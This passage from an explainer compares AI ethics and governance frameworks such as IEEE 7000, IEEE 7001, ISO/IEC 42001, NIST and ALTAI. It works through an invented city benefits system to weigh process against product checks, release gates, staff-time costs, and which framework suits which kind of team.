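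The disagreement matters less for a team that can use both. If a team has to choose one, the better choice probably depends on how well its members know the people affected. Former benefits officers designing a screen for benefits officers can make do with a list, because they will fill in the details from experience. They are more likely to guess wrong when designing a letter for claimants.

### Checking a process or checking the product

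IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework mostly concern an organisation's processes, while IEEE 7001 concerns what a system does. The argument for focusing on process is that no committee can specify in advance what every system should provide to every person. A good process can also deal with problems that did not exist when the committee met, such as language models that produce fluent but false explanations.

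The argument for checking the product rather than the design process is that the claimant receives only the notice. The invented city could interview everyone, rank its values, number every row of the register and still send her a letter she can't follow. A buyer can also test a product without trusting the maker's records of how it was designed. But a product test can only check for what somebody decided to specify.

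Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, criticises the AI Act, the IEEE 7000 series and the NIST framework for offering high-level guidance without enforceable controls. Catapang proposes "gates" at each stage from data collection to monitoring. A system must meet numerical thresholds, pass legal and procedural checks, and stay within limits on carbon and water use before it can move to the next stage. Software can run some of the checks and block a release that fails.

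Catapang has set out in advance how to evaluate the gates but does not yet claim that they work better than existing approaches. The criticism also fits IEEE 7001 less well than the others, since a team could easily use one of its levels as a gate. A gate would still help the city. The city's value register contains the 80% requirement for the claimant's notice, but a manager could launch without the test. A gate would prevent this, provided the manager cannot switch it off.

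The UK committee similarly thought that teams can hardly treat ethics separately from the rest of system design, and it pointed to an existing standard that covers a system's whole life. This seems right as practical advice, because a team that tracks transparency requirements in the same software as its other requirements will see them at each release, but can easily overlook them if they are only in an ethics report.

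### Thoroughness and cost

The documents themselves cost little. IEEE 7000 is free to read through IEEE SA, so a team need not buy the joint edition, which contains the same text. ALTAI, Ethics by Design for AI and the NIST framework are also free. ISO/IEC 42001 is for sale, and certification adds auditors' fees, which recur because certifiers conduct follow-up audits.

Staff time is the larger expense. In an invented example, the city's Value Lead spends 60 days on IEEE 7000, eight people attend each of four one-day workshops, and 24 interviewees give half a day each, for a total of 60 + 32 + 12 = 104 days. Six employees could complete ALTAI in two days each, or 12 days in all. At 400 euros a day, IEEE 7000 would cost 41,600 euros in staff time and ALTAI 4,800.

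In the city's invented sample, officers wrongly refused 51 of 400 flagged claimants, which would amount to about 255 people a year. If the longer process prevented only one in ten of those refusals, it would cost roughly 1,500 euros for each person it helped in the first year, and less if the improvement lasted. Many councils would consider that reasonable when someone would otherwise lose her home, but the same sum would be hard to justify for software that sorts e-mails.

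The bigger costs come from acting on the results. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that an organisation may have to build a component itself, and that not every investor will pay to benefit stakeholders, but argue that the method leads to more durable investments. That is plausible, since redesigning a letter before launch is cheaper than reopening a year of refusals, but they offer no financial figures. A better justification for the expense is that the organisation owes it to the people affected, whether or not it saves money.

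### Which framework suits which team

| Team | Where to start | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| A public body building a system that affects people's income or housing | IEEE 7000 | IEEE 7001 levels, and ALTAI as a check for gaps |
| A small company with a low-risk product | The ALTAI questions on transparency | Conversations with a few people the product affects |
| Researchers exploring a technology with no fixed product yet | Value sensitive design | A value hierarchy once the design settles |
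| A project applying for EU research money | Ethics by Design for AI | Interviews while the objectives can still change |
| An American organisation with an existing risk department | The NIST framework | IEEE 7001 levels as things to measure |
| A large company with dozens of AI systems | ISO/IEC 42001 | IEEE 7000 for the few riskiest systems |
| A buyer of finished software | IEEE 7001 levels in the tender | Its own test with real users |

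The frameworks are fairly easy to combine because they do different jobs, and some share a history. Technology and Society's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* lists value sensitive design first among the earlier work that the standard was meant to respect. A team can therefore use interview techniques from value sensitive design and record the results in an IEEE 7000 register.

Combining these frameworks can duplicate paperwork. If the invented city gave ISO/IEC 42001 to its compliance office, ALTAI to its lawyers and IEEE 7000 to the Value Lead, it could have three descriptions of the same notice and update only one when the notice changed. It should keep a single register with a column for each framework. The row for the claimant's notice could then serve as an ethical value requirement under IEEE 7000, evidence for a "why?" level under IEEE 7001, an answer to ALTAI's question about whether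 people understand, and a measurement under the NIST framework.

After the interviews, the city should use ALTAI to check for anything the interviews missed, and it should set the IEEE 7001 levels before it signs a contract with a supplier. ISO/IEC 42001 can wait until the city runs several AI systems and needs a common way to manage them. If money runs short, the city should cut the certificate rather than the interviews, because it has no customers to reassure and has never met many of the claimants.
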